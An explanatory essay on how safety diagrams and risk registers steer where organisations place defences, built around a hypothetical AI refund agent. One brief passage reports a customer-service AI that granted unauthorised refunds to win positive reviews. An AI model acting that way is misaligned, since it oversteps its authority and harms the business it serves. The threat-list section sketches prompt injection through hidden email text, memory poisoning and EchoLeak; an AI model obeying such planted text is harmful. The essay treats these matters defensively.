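# How the diagrams and mental models of safety practitioners shape where they put defences

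## What safety diagrams are and what they decide

A safety diagram is a simplified picture of a system and the ways it can cause harm. Safety staff in factories, power stations and airlines have long used these diagrams to decide where to put defences, and the people who protect artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do the same. A defence is anything people add to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a lock, an alarm, a spending limit or a manager who must approve a payment.

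No diagram shows every place where a defence could go. Money and staff may go to the places that are easiest to see on the page, whether or not the danger is greatest there. There is little research on whether this happens. Le Coze and Reiman (2023), in *Visualising Safety, an Exploration*, remark that safety work is full of diagrams, charts and posters, but few people have studied their effects.

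A representation is a diagram, table or list that stands for a system and its dangers, on paper or on a screen where several people can look at it together. A mental model is the picture in one person's head of how a system works and how it can fail. It may come from a diagram, but also from training, past accidents or guesswork.

Hazards and threats are easy to confuse. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, with or without an attacker. An unlocked medicine cabinet is a hazard even if nobody in the house means any harm. A threat is a way someone or something could cause harm to a system or through it, such as theft by someone who knows about the cabinet. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), likewise reserves "hazard" for potential danger and uses "incident" for harm that has occurred.

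An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In training, developers feed it very large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers when the model makes mistakes. Training begins with broad pre-training, followed by post-training, which shapes the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding answers people prefer. Evaluation means testing what a model can do or how it behaves, often before release. Deployment means putting it to real use, usually inside a larger product with filters and links to other software.

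An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, over many steps and with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service among the tasks for which developers have built agents.

### One refund agent, drawn four ways

An online shop might hand its customer email to an agent that reads each message, looks up the order in the shop's database and issues a refund if the shop's rules allow one. The shop pays the model's developer for access, but it connected the email account, database and payment tool itself. To decide where to put their defences, the shop's staff could draw the agent in any of four common ways.

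A pipeline diagram shows a system as a sequence of stages. The one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has six: data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. In this diagram, the refund agent starts as collected text, becomes a model at the developer, gets its payment tool at integration, begins answering customers at deployment, and is then monitored.

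Someone looking for defences on this drawing will tend to go box by box. The developer can filter the training data and train the model to ignore instructions inside a customer's message. The shop can withhold tools the agent does not need and read the agent's logs once it is running. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, contains a companion report on agents that lists ten principles in a similar order. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, comes under design and development. Interruptibility and human oversight come under operation and monitoring.

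The staff may overlook that nearly everything that can go wrong with a refund happens inside a single box on the pipeline diagram, "deployment". Within that box, a stranger's email arrives, the model reads it and queries the database, and the payment tool sends money. The diagram has no obvious place for a check between the query and the payment.

The diagram also makes it hard to see the way back to earlier stages. If monitoring turns up a run of false claims, somebody has to return to the integration stage and tighten the payment tool, but the arrows point forward. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of defences for AI models that predict how an environment will change, places safeguards on a six-stage lifecycle and warns about this gap. Safeguards form a safety architecture only if the links between them are explicit, so that an alarm at one stage reaches someone with the authority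 to act at another in time for them to respond.

It also matters how a diagram divides the work into stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has six stages and includes tests in post-training, with no separate stage for evaluation. Singapore AISI has a phase called "Testing and Deployment". For the same refund agent, staff who work from the Singapore version have a heading where somebody will expect to find a test.

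The shop could also draw its defences as layers in series, so that harm requires all of them to fail. Engineers call this layered defence, or defence in depth. The best-known drawing of it is the Swiss cheese model, which shows each defence as a slice with holes. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) includes a version for AI with four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and society's ability to absorb and recover from harm.

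For the refund agent, the slices might be a model trained to distrust instructions in emails, a filter that scans incoming messages, a second AI model that compares each proposed refund with the shop's rules, and a person who reviews the day's refunds every evening. People looking at this drawing will naturally ask whether there are enough slices, and they should, because single defences against hostile text are weak. Bengio and colleagues report, from developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, that attackers with ten attempts could still get harmful instructions past a model about half the time.

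The drawing is less helpful for seeing what the slices have in common. If the filter and the second model run on the same underlying AI model and read the same email, one cleverly worded message may get past both. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* says that defences should draw on partly independent observations, models and authority. A row of slices also doesn't bring to mind the option of removing the hazard. The shop could let the agent prepare refunds and leave the payment to a clerk. That would change what the agent can do, but a person counting barriers may never think of it.

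A threat list is a named set of threats that people use to plan or check defences. The refund agent has a ready-made one. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit body that publishes security guidance, and OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 contributors on a list of the ten most critical security risks for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce all ten, and several fit the shop closely:

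- Agent goal hijack: a customer's email contains hidden text that tells the agent to refund every order on the account.
- Identity and privilege abuse: the agent's login opens more of the shop's systems than refunds require, and an attacker makes use of it.
- Memory and context poisoning: a customer gets the agent to store a false note about what the shop owes them, and the agent relies on the note weeks later.
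- Human-agent trust exploitation: the agent writes a polished justification, and a tired supervisor approves a bad refund.

A list like this is good at producing specific defences. Fidelis Security, a security vendor, illustrates another entry, tool misuse, with almost the same shop. A support bot meant to look up orders can also pay out refunds because its access token permits more than the job needs. The remedies are narrow permissions and a confirmation step before any destructive action. The list also corrects people's habit, carried over from chatbots, of inspecting the wording of answers. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* observes that agents' failures are usually bad outcomes rather than bad output. For example, an agent can issue a wrongful refund and send a courteous, accurate email with it.

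Harm that involves no attacker is harder to find on a security list. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a summary of a CNBC report by Barbara Booth, mentions a customer-service AI that, without being attacked, granted unauthorised refunds to collect positive reviews. A careful reader could file the case under OWASP's tenth entry, rogue agents, which covers misaligned and self-directed behaviour. But someone who works down the list asking "how would a criminal do this?" will probably not think of an agent that tries too hard to please customers.

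The last kind of picture is the risk register, a table of risks with a score, an owner and a planned response for each. The scores often come from a risk matrix, a grid that turns bands of likelihood and severity into a priority. The shop's register might contain these rows, with made-up scores from multiplying likelihood by severity:

| Risk | Likelihood (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Score | Owner | Planned response |
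|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays refunds that the rules forbid | 4 | 2 | 8 | Finance | Check a sample of refunds each week |
| Agent reveals one customer's order to another | 2 | 4 | 8 | Legal | Scan outgoing email for personal data |
| Agent turns down valid refunds | 3 | 2 | 6 | Customer service | Add a complaints form |

Unlike the other three pictures, the register shows who has to do what. It leads people to favour defences that one department can run and report on. But it treats each row separately. A single hostile email could cause both of the top two harms, and giving the agent access only to the orders of the customer who is writing would reduce both. The engineers would have to make that change, and they own neither row. Finance and Legal each have a sensible response in place, but neither response addresses the common cause.

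### What simplification does

All four pictures must leave things out. The model inside the refund agent is an enormous collection of numbers whose workings even its developer understands poorly, and databases, staff, customers and banks surround it. A complete description would be useless in a meeting, where the staff need something small enough to take in at once and argue over.

The classic account of why a good picture helps is Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). The paper distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything in one can also be worked out from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally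 equivalent but not computationally equivalent, because a person can see the graph's peak at once but has to search for it in the table.

Larkin and Simon attribute the difference between diagrams and text mostly to search and recognition. In text, the facts needed for one inference may be far apart, so the reader has to search for them. A diagram organises facts by location, so facts that belong together are often side by side, and the next step is often beside them. Their worked example is a physics problem with three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, and everyone they watched try it drew a sketch.

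In the shop example, a picture can influence the choice of defences in two ways. First, it can leave out a connection. The pipeline has no line from the customer's email to the payment tool, so nobody can find that link by studying the diagram. Second, a picture's arrangement can affect how soon somebody thinks of a defence. For example, a rule that a clerk must approve any refund above £50 could appear on all four pictures, but in a different place on each. It could be part of the integration stage, a slice, an answer to tool misuse or a planned response in the Finance row.

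An omission from a safety diagram is easier to fix than a misleading arrangement, because a colleague can point to the gap and draw the missing line. When the arrangement misleads, the individual elements are all correct, so there is no specific error to point to.

What people see in a diagram also depends on what they already know. In Larkin and Simon's chessboard example, anyone can see where the pieces stand, but an expert also sees an open file, a clear column of squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only some empty squares. An experienced fraud investigator might likewise look at the shop's pipeline and notice straight away that strangers can write to something that moves money. So a diagram does not by itself determine what a reader concludes, and someone with a rich mental model can get a good answer from a poor diagram.

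Still, attention to one danger leaves less for others. In a chapter of the book edited by Le Coze and Reiman, Patrick Waterson quotes the sociologist Barry Turner: "a way of seeing … is always also a way of not seeing". Turner was referring to what he called the decoy problem, in which people work hard on a well-defined source of danger and miss a worse one behind it.

### How to tell whether a picture steered a defence

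The shop and its oversights are imaginary. To show that a diagram changed where a real organisation put its defences, one has to rule out other explanations. Suppose the shop spends its whole safety budget on an email filter. The layered diagram may have made a filter look like the obvious missing slice. A vendor may have had one on sale that took an afternoon to install. Or the manager may have compared five options carefully and picked the filter for good reasons. An outside observer would see the same result in each case. The evidence comes in three grades, according to how well it distinguishes these explanations.

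The strongest test is an experiment that changes only the picture. A researcher randomly assigns safety staff to two groups, gives both the same facts about the refund agent and the same budget, and shows one group a pipeline diagram and the other a threat list. If the groups then place their defences differently, the picture is the cause, because cost, time pressure and facts were equal. The experiment's weakness is that it is unrealistic, since participants spend pretend money for an hour and nobody challenges their plan afterwards.

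The next kind of evidence is an inquiry whose minutes, drafts and testimony can show that particular people had a particular diagram in front of them and reasoned from it. This is evidence about real decisions with real stakes, but it usually concerns one case, and nobody can rerun the decision with a different diagram. One example, which Le Coze and Reiman call a landmark, is Edward Tufte's study of the charts behind the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Tufte found that the engineers were right to link cold weather to trouble with the seals in the shuttle's boosters, but that their charts failed to show the link. Anyone can check his reading against the charts, but the charts cannot establish whether a better one would have stopped the launch.

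The weakest grade of evidence is a match between the picture and the place where effort goes. If an industry draws its systems in stages, and most of its safeguards are at the stages with the biggest boxes, the picture may have guided the effort. But people may have drawn big boxes where they were already doing a lot of work, or something else may explain both. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the entries on the OWASP list respond to incidents that had already happened, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. A company that bought a defence against EchoLeak after reading about it in the news would match the list even if nobody there had read the list.

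Advice is even weaker evidence than a match, but it shows how a list could influence a budget. Digital Applied tells business leaders in a marketing guide that every risk on the OWASP list "maps to a budget line and a role". Companies that took this literally would fund ten things because the list has ten entries. The guide is not evidence that any company has done so.

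## How the layout of a diagram changes judgements of risk

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments that change the picture of a danger but not the facts. They usually ask participants how likely various failures are, and rarely ask them to spend money.

### The car that fails to start

A fault tree is a diagram with a failure at the top and its possible causes on branches below. Each branch divides into more specific causes, and engineers attach probabilities to them to estimate how often the whole system will fail. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, show a fault tree for radioactive waste in a salt mine, with branches for volcanoes, meteorites, accidental drilling and a badly sealed shaft. There is little experience with a hazard this new, so somebody has to judge which causes belong on the tree.

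In 1978, the same three psychologists tested what happens when a fault tree for a car that won't start leaves out some of the causes. In *Fault Trees*, a reprint of the 1978 paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) point out that these trees come in many formats, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident.

The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. Each of these listed specific causes, such as corroded terminals or lights left on overnight. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". College students read the tree and estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start were due to problems in each branch.

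One group saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three branches, and the instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. Students with a shorter tree should therefore have moved the share of the missing branches into "all other problems". These are the average answers, in per cent:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
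|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have received | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The 46.8% is the sum of what the full-tree group gave to starting, ignition, mischief and "other". Students who could not see the first three of those branches gave "other" only 14%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind". Most of the missing share went to the branches still on the page. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although the students had no new information about batteries.

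Nobody counted real breakdowns, so each group's judgements can be compared only with the other group's. The experiment therefore shows that the students' answers depended on the drawing, but not which drawing led to more accurate answers.

A follow-up study found the same pattern. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged the car less likely to fail at all, a result that matters more for safety work. A short list of causes can make a system look safer, as well as making the listed causes look more important.

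The psychologists varied two other features of the tree. Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), a contractor's summary of research for the US Department of Defense, records that adding detail to some or all of the tree had little effect. But when the researchers presented one branch as two, people gave its causes more weight in total. The number of main headings seems to matter more than the amount of writing under them. If the same holds for pipeline diagrams, splitting the "deployment" box in two would raise the weight people give its dangers more than a long list inside one box would.

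The researchers also tried the car tree on professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have given "all other problems" 44.1%, but they gave it 21.5%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students who saw the same shortened tree moved about 16%. But with so few mechanics, the difference could be due to chance, and even they left more than half of the missing share out of "other". In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported a similar bias among hospitality managers who judged why a restaurant might do badly.

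### Why people overlook a missing branch

At least three reasons could explain why people give "all other problems" too little weight, and they have different implications for anyone who draws safety diagrams.

One explanation is availability, people's tendency to judge something as likely if examples of it come to mind easily. A branch printed on the diagram brings its own examples to mind, while the words "all other problems" bring up almost none.

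Another explanation is ambiguity, since many causes fit under more than one heading. A student who sees no branch for the starting system may count a bad cable to the starter motor under "battery". That student has not forgotten the cable, and has a good reason to give the battery a larger share.

The reader may instead trust the person who drew the tree, and assume that a competent engineer would have included the main causes, so any left out must be rare. If this explanation, known as credibility, is correct, the students' answers were fairly reasonable.

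Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguished the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and ambiguity made the estimates worse wherever the tree's designer could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although the participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

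People apparently overlooked the causes missing from the tree rather than reasoning that they must be rare. But a tree handed out in a psychology experiment has no reputation, and readers might have more trust in a diagram from a regulator or a famous laboratory.

### The pull towards an even split

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people dividing probability among several categories start by giving each an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimates therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence.

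Even the wording of a question can change a judgement of risk. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, uses the weather as an example. Someone who has to judge whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, hotter or not hotter, and start from a probability of one half. If the question is which day will be hottest, the same person may think of seven days and start from one seventh for the same event.

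A simple formula describes the pull:

judged share = λ/n + (1−λ)p

Here n is the number of categories, p is the share the person would otherwise assign to a category, and λ is how strongly the layout pulls them towards an even split. If λ is 0, the layout has no effect. If λ is 1, the person ignores what they know and gives each category the same share. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this form, which mixes a person's support for an event with a prior belief in equal shares, each with its own weight.

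Suppose the online shop with the refund agent has a list of four threats, and its security manager would otherwise believe that hostile emails account for 10% of the danger. With λ at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the list changes this to:

0.5/4 + 0.5 × 10% = 12.5% + 5% = 17.5%

Now a colleague splits the entry into "hostile text in the message" and "hostile text in an attachment", each with a p of 5%. The list has five entries, and each of the new ones gets:

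0.5/5 + 0.5 × 5% = 10% + 2.5% = 12.5%

Together they come to 25%, so the judged share of hostile emails has risen from 17.5% even though the emails are just as dangerous as before. The combined share of the other three threats has fallen from 82.5% to 75%.

Under the formula, big threats also look smaller than they are. In a list of four where one threat has a p of 70% and the others have 10% each, the manager judges the big one at 47.5% and the small ones at 17.5%. A threat seven times as likely as each of the others seems less than three times as likely. This happens even if nobody splits a threat, because listing one large threat and three small ones with equal spacing is enough, and most threat lists for AI look like that.

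Fox and Clemen found partition dependence across five studies, for both separate events and quantities on a continuous scale. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it, but top experts in decision analysis, whom organisations hire to help them estimate probabilities, were also susceptible.

According to Fox and Clemen, availability and ambiguity cannot fully account for partition dependence. But an even split doesn't seem to fully account for the car experiment either. In the full tree, the three branches that were later removed plus "all other problems" made up four of the seven categories. In the shortened trees, "all other problems" had to cover all of those causes and was one of four categories. Even if students had split probability evenly across the categories (λ = 1, its maximum), the share given to those causes would have fallen from four sevenths to one quarter, a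 drop of 32 percentage points. The actual drops were about 33 points in one group of students and 38 in the other. Something besides the even split must have lowered the probability students gave to "all other problems", and availability is the obvious candidate.

Risk tables that end with a row called "other" may give that row too little protection. The students gave "other" less than an equal share, even when it stood for about half of what could go wrong. The bias towards an even split would, by itself, have given the row at least some protection, since every row starts with an equal share.

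### Tables against drawings

While the fault-tree studies changed the content of the diagram, other researchers kept the content the same and tested whether people understand a security risk better from a table or a drawing. Companies mostly use tables to present security risks, while academics tend to recommend graphical methods.

Cognitive fit theory, which goes back to Iris Vessey, supported the academics' view. It holds that people do best when the format suits the task, and it predicts that a drawing should show relationships better than a table does. Security risks involve many relationships. For example, an attacker uses a weakness, the weakness exposes data, and a defence blocks the attacker.

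Labunets, Massacci and colleagues tested this in two studies in two countries, with 69 and 83 participants, who answered questions about a security risk assessment using either a table or a diagram. Participants with tables did better on simple questions, and often on complex ones too. To explain this, Labunets and colleagues extend Vessey's theory by proposing that tables can also capture relationships that run in a line. A row that goes from an attacker to a weakness to a defence lets the reader follow the chain from left to right.

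Those participants were mostly students, so the researchers then tested professionals. *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* reports an online experiment with 61 professionals who had an average of nine years of work experience. The experiment compared a table, a diagram made mainly of icons, and a plainer diagram with text labels in the style of UML, a standard notation for diagrams of software.

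The researchers scored the answers on precision, the share of a person's answers that were correct, and recall, the share of all the correct answers that the person found. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, a short account of this research, reports that people scored highest on both with the table. Text labels helped people do better with the labelled diagram than with the icons.

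This fits Larkin and Simon's point that a good format saves the reader from searching. A drawing has no advantage of its own if the reader has to search through icons for a fact that a table puts in a labelled column.

When people had to produce an assessment rather than read one, graphical methods did better in short experiments, but the results were mixed or about equal in exercises that lasted several days.

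All of these comparisons measure how well people extract what is on the page. A clear table may not help people notice a missing row, and could even make an incomplete assessment more convincing. The refund agent's risk register is easy to read, but reading it carefully will not reveal a risk that nobody entered.

### What weakens the effect

Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate and less biased when branches were missing, but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

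Asking people to list other possible causes before they give their estimates can backfire. In Ofir's study, people who had to come up with more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a *smaller* share than people who had to come up with fewer. Finding many reasons felt hard, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. This mainly affected people with little knowledge of the subject, while those with more knowledge relied on the reasons they had recalled.

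The same brainstorming session might therefore produce different results depending on who takes part. Experienced fraud investigators who easily list ten more ways to cheat the refund agent may conclude that the original list left out a lot, while new staff who struggle to reach ten may conclude that it was nearly complete. Decisions and Designs report that listing examples from memory improved people's estimates of a category's size on one task but made no difference on another. They warn that where the method doesn't work, it may still make people more confident.

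Warnings do not seem to help much. The students with the car tree read that its categories were probably incomplete, but they still assigned most of the missing share to the wrong categories. In related research on causes of death, explaining the availability bias to people did not make their estimates more accurate.

Changing the diagram probably works better. A designer can give an important cause its own branch and define the branches clearly enough that each cause fits under only one. Two people can also divide up the same dangers independently and compare their estimates. If hostile email looks twice as important on one list as on the other, the way they divided the dangers may be affecting their estimates.

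The formula suggests another correction. Suppose a manager judges one danger at a time against everything else, so that n is always 2, and suppose λ is 0.5. The manager judges a data leak with a p of 10% to be 30% likely, a wrongful refund with a p of 30% to be 40% likely, and the chance of either one to be 45%. Subtracting the refund's 40% from 45% leaves 5 points for the leak, and subtracting the leak's 30% leaves 15 points for the refund. The subtraction cancels the even-split term, so the refund is again three times as likely as the leak. This works only if the pull towards an even split is equally strong in every question, which may not be true of real people.

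Strigini (1996) argues in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* that an expert who calls a fault tree complete is probably relying on memories of complete and incomplete trees for similar systems. The expert may not notice flaws they have never met before. People who have protected payment systems for 20 years have seen many omissions, but nobody has that much experience with AI agents that can issue refunds.

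### From judgements to budgets

None of this proves that a company will spend its money in the wrong place. Besides the probability of a threat, the shop has to consider how much harm it would do, what a defence would cost and how well that defence would work. It might sensibly spend nothing on a likely but trivial problem and still pay for a cheap, effective defence against a rare one.

There is some evidence that grouping directly affects how people allocate money. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) studied people's tendency to spread their choices over the available options. The way options were grouped affected how people divided money among beneficiaries, chose from a menu and spread enjoyable experiences over future periods. This effect, called partition dependence, was weaker among people with more relevant experience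 and among those with stronger preferences.

This makes it more plausible that a list of ten threats could nudge a company towards budgeting a similar amount for each. But people in such a study may divide money evenly among beneficiaries because it seems fair, and a security team doesn't have that reason to spend evenly across threats.

The experiment closest to a real safety budget decision found a much smaller effect. In *Effects of information security risk visualization on managerial decision making*, Yildiz and Böhme (2017) asked 85 educated professionals to make an investment decision for a fictional company with a security problem. All of them read a description of the case, and 41 of them, chosen at random, also saw a diagram of the company's systems and their security properties.

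The diagram made people more confident in their decision and made the risk seem greater. It had no significant effect on the investment they chose or on how well they understood the problem. Yildiz and Böhme call this preliminary evidence, and a sample of 85 could easily miss a modest effect. Still, extra confidence without extra understanding is worrying, particularly in someone about to present the plan to a board.

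Yildiz and Böhme added a drawing to a complete text, so everyone in their experiment had a full description of the dangers. Fischhoff and his colleagues removed branches, and Fox and his colleagues regrouped the options. The difference in results suggests that the choice of categories influences judgements more than the presence of a drawing does. None of these experiments gave security staff a budget and varied only the categories.

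In a company, unlike in a laboratory, colleagues can point out that a branch is missing. But they may also have reasons to leave a familiar diagram unchanged, especially if auditors, managers and other departments already use it.

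## How a diagram gains authority in an organisation

A sketch on a whiteboard has little authority, because anyone in the room can rub out a box and draw it somewhere else. A year later the same sketch may be a page in the company's safety policy with a manager's name in every box, and moving a box may need the agreement of four departments. Sociologists have described this process, though usually one step at a time and mostly among scientists, engineers and accountants.

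Suppose the security manager at the online shop with the refund agent sketches the agent as five boxes: incoming email, model, order database, payment tool and daily review. She runs out of room and leaves out the agent's memory, where it stores notes about customers. The sketch becomes a shared document. Each box then gets an owner, each owner gets a budget line, and eventually an auditor checks one number per box.

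### From a sketch to a document that travels

The sociologist Kathryn Henderson watched design engineers at a company that made turbine engine packages. In *Flexible Sketches and Inflexible Data Bases* (1991), she reports that they could hardly hold a meeting without a drawing. If nobody had brought one, somebody fetched or sketched one. Henderson called these drawings "conscription devices" because anyone who wanted a say in the design had to help make or correct the drawing. Engineers changed paper sketches freely as they talked, but computer-aided design systems made informal changes harder.

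When a customer-service worker at the shop is uneasy about the agent, people will soon ask her which box in the diagram she means. If she is worried about the agent's memory, no box fits, but she can still add one.

People then take the drawing out of the room where it was made. *Visualisation and Cognition* (1986), by the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour, uses a story about the explorer La Pérouse to explain why this matters. La Pérouse landed on Sakhalin in 1787 and wanted to know whether it was an island. One of the inhabitants drew a map in the sand, and when the tide threatened to wash it away, another redrew it in a notebook. The inhabitants could always draw another map, but La Pérouse needed one he could carry back to Versailles.

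Latour called such drawings "immutable mobiles" because they can move from place to place without their content changing. People can enlarge or shrink them without changing their proportions. A minister in Versailles could lay La Pérouse's map beside maps from other voyages. A courtier who doubted the coastline could not go and look at it, so he would have needed another map to dispute La Pérouse's.

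The shop's board is in the same position as the courtier. Its members receive a tidy slide with five boxes, but they were not in the room when somebody mentioned the memory. According to a 2012 article on the Mars rover Curiosity in *Risk&Regulation*, a London School of Economics (LSE) magazine, risk registers and heat maps cause a similar loss of detail, because they lead their users away from particular facts about a risk and towards generalities that fit on one page.

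A widely used diagram can be applied where it does not fit. Safety specialists often picture an organisation with a "sharp end", where pilots or nurses work directly with the danger, and a "blunt end", where distant managers set the conditions. A chapter in Le Coze and Reiman's book applies this picture to climate change. It argues that international negotiators are at the sharp end because they can act on the global climate directly, while citizens are at the blunt end because they mostly supply the negotiators' mandate. This reverses the first impression that citizens resemble front-line workers and politicians resemble managers. By the chapter's argument, someone who relied on that impression would put the remedy at the wrong end.

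### One drawing with several readings

Departments can adopt a drawing without first agreeing on what it means. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer showed this in a 1989 study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors and trappers, who wanted different things from the work. The amateurs' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists filled the same outline of the state with shaded ecological zones.

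Star and Griesemer called things like the outline map "boundary objects". A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. *The visual side of safety*, a chapter on drawings in high-risk industries, applies the idea to the Swiss cheese model. It also treats the model as an inscription, in Latour's sense, and as a performative object, meaning that the drawing helps change the practice it depicts.

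At the shop, Finance sees the "payment tool" box as the point where money leaves the company. Engineers see a piece of software with permissions, and Legal sees a contract with a payment provider. All three can approve the diagram in one meeting. Finance may leave believing that the engineers will check each refund against the rules, while the engineers believe that Finance will.

Petersen's *Visualizing risk* (2017) compares two intertwined maps of the 2007 wildfires in Southern California. Aligning people and technology in support of each map changed how the mapmakers approached risk, threat and uncertainty.

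The expected reader also has an influence. In *One consociate mechanism for the distribution of knowledge*, Anderson examines a corporate risk register as something people write for an imagined "proper reader". The writers adapt the register's structure to that reader, and the structure shapes what the risk analysis means. If the shop's staff imagine a board member with four minutes to spare, they will probably prefer rows that a board member can understand and approve in that time.

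### Names in the boxes

Once a manager's name is in a box on the diagram, that manager has a reason to care what the box covers, because broader responsibilities may bring more staff but also bring more blame.

Vine (2020), in *Riskwork in the construction of Heathrow Terminal 2*, studies this problem in a £2.5 billion project. For the airport's earlier Terminal 5, the client had carried the risk of the whole programme and encouraged suppliers to solve problems together. For Terminal 2 it began with a stricter arrangement, in which a "pain-gain" formula divided the cost of overruns among the parties and the contract gave each a clear area of responsibility. Vine calls the resulting attitude "boundary preservation".

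The reporting then changed in three phases. At first the parties worried about agreeing on "one version of the truth". Next, the client used a dashboard to plan its strategy. In the last phase, a "golden thread" of incentives, measures and meetings brought the suppliers into discussions of risk. In the unsettled periods between phases, people noticed "residual" risks that the existing reports left out, and the client changed its reports, meetings and measures to include them.

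In Vine's account, the parties used the dashboards and reports to measure risks, and also to settle which risks were visible and who should be accountable for them. Terminal 2 opened in June 2014, on time and within budget. A single project cannot establish that the changes in reporting were the reason, but the case does show that people can reconsider an official picture of the risks after managers have signed it off. Giving someone the job of looking for what the picture omits probably helps.

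### Categories that can receive money

A budget needs categories, and a diagram supplies ready-made ones. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied the effects of categories in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). One of their cases is the Nursing Interventions Classification, a list of the things nurses do for patients, which researchers at the University of Iowa began compiling in the 1980s. Hospital records had contained little about nurses' work, so it was hard to study or to defend in arguments about resources. The list made much of that work visible, but it also made the work easier for managers to monitor, and anything that didn't fit an entry remained as hard to see as before.

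The shop's finance department copies the diagram's five boxes onto its budget form. The form has no line for the agent's memory, though nobody at the shop ever decided that the memory was safe. An engineer who wants £8,000 to limit what the agent can store there has to ask for it under "model" or "order database", and the owners of those budget lines have other plans for the money.

A category can also be missing because someone argued for it and lost. *The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies* reports a long-term case study of a very large project, in which an official risk framework, its visual tools and the consultants who ran it determined what counted as a risk. The article calls the uncertainties that were included "pure risks" and those excluded after disagreement "impure risks". Unlike the students in the car experiment, who apparently never thought of the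 missing branches, people on this project had thought of the missing risks. More brainstorming would not have helped, because they lacked the power to decide what went into the framework.

Finance offers an example on a much larger scale. According to an LSE article on risk work, the danger from banks' links with one another was poorly represented before the 2008 financial crisis, which a senior practitioner called an "intellectual failure". Afterwards specialists put great effort into modelling and analysing those links. The example supports the view that a danger gets little attention when diagrams and models don't show it. It also suggests that an event can change how people represent a danger, since most of the new models came after the crisis.

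### A measure that auditors can check

Mike Power, a professor of accounting at the LSE, has done the most to explain the last step. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that organisations under pressure to prove they are well run change their work so that it produces records for inspectors. His *Organized Uncertainty* (2007) extends the argument to risk management, where a good record of how a company handles risk can become a goal in its own right.

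An auditor can easily confirm that a register exists, lists an owner for every risk and was updated this year, but will find it much harder to tell whether the defences would stop a determined thief. Tim Leech, a risk consultant writing in the same issue of *Risk&Regulation*, complains that hundreds of British companies "religiously" update their registers each year to comply with reporting rules, with little evidence that this improves their governance. This is his opinion, and he offers no data on registers.

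Leech gives a figure for a related practice, the certification of accounting controls. Since 2002, American law has required the heads of public companies to certify that these controls work, and larger companies also need an auditor's opinion. By his account, as many as one in eight of these certifications turned out to be wrong at the peak in 2006, when companies had to correct accounts they had already certified. Evidently, a defence can fail to work despite a signed record that it does, even when senior people are answerable for both.

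The shop measures the "daily review" box by the percentage of refunds that a supervisor looks at each evening. A tired supervisor can reach 100% by clicking quickly. The security manager could have added the memory to the diagram with one stroke of the pen on the first morning. If she adds it now, this year's figures will no longer be comparable with last year's, and she will have to explain the change to the auditor.

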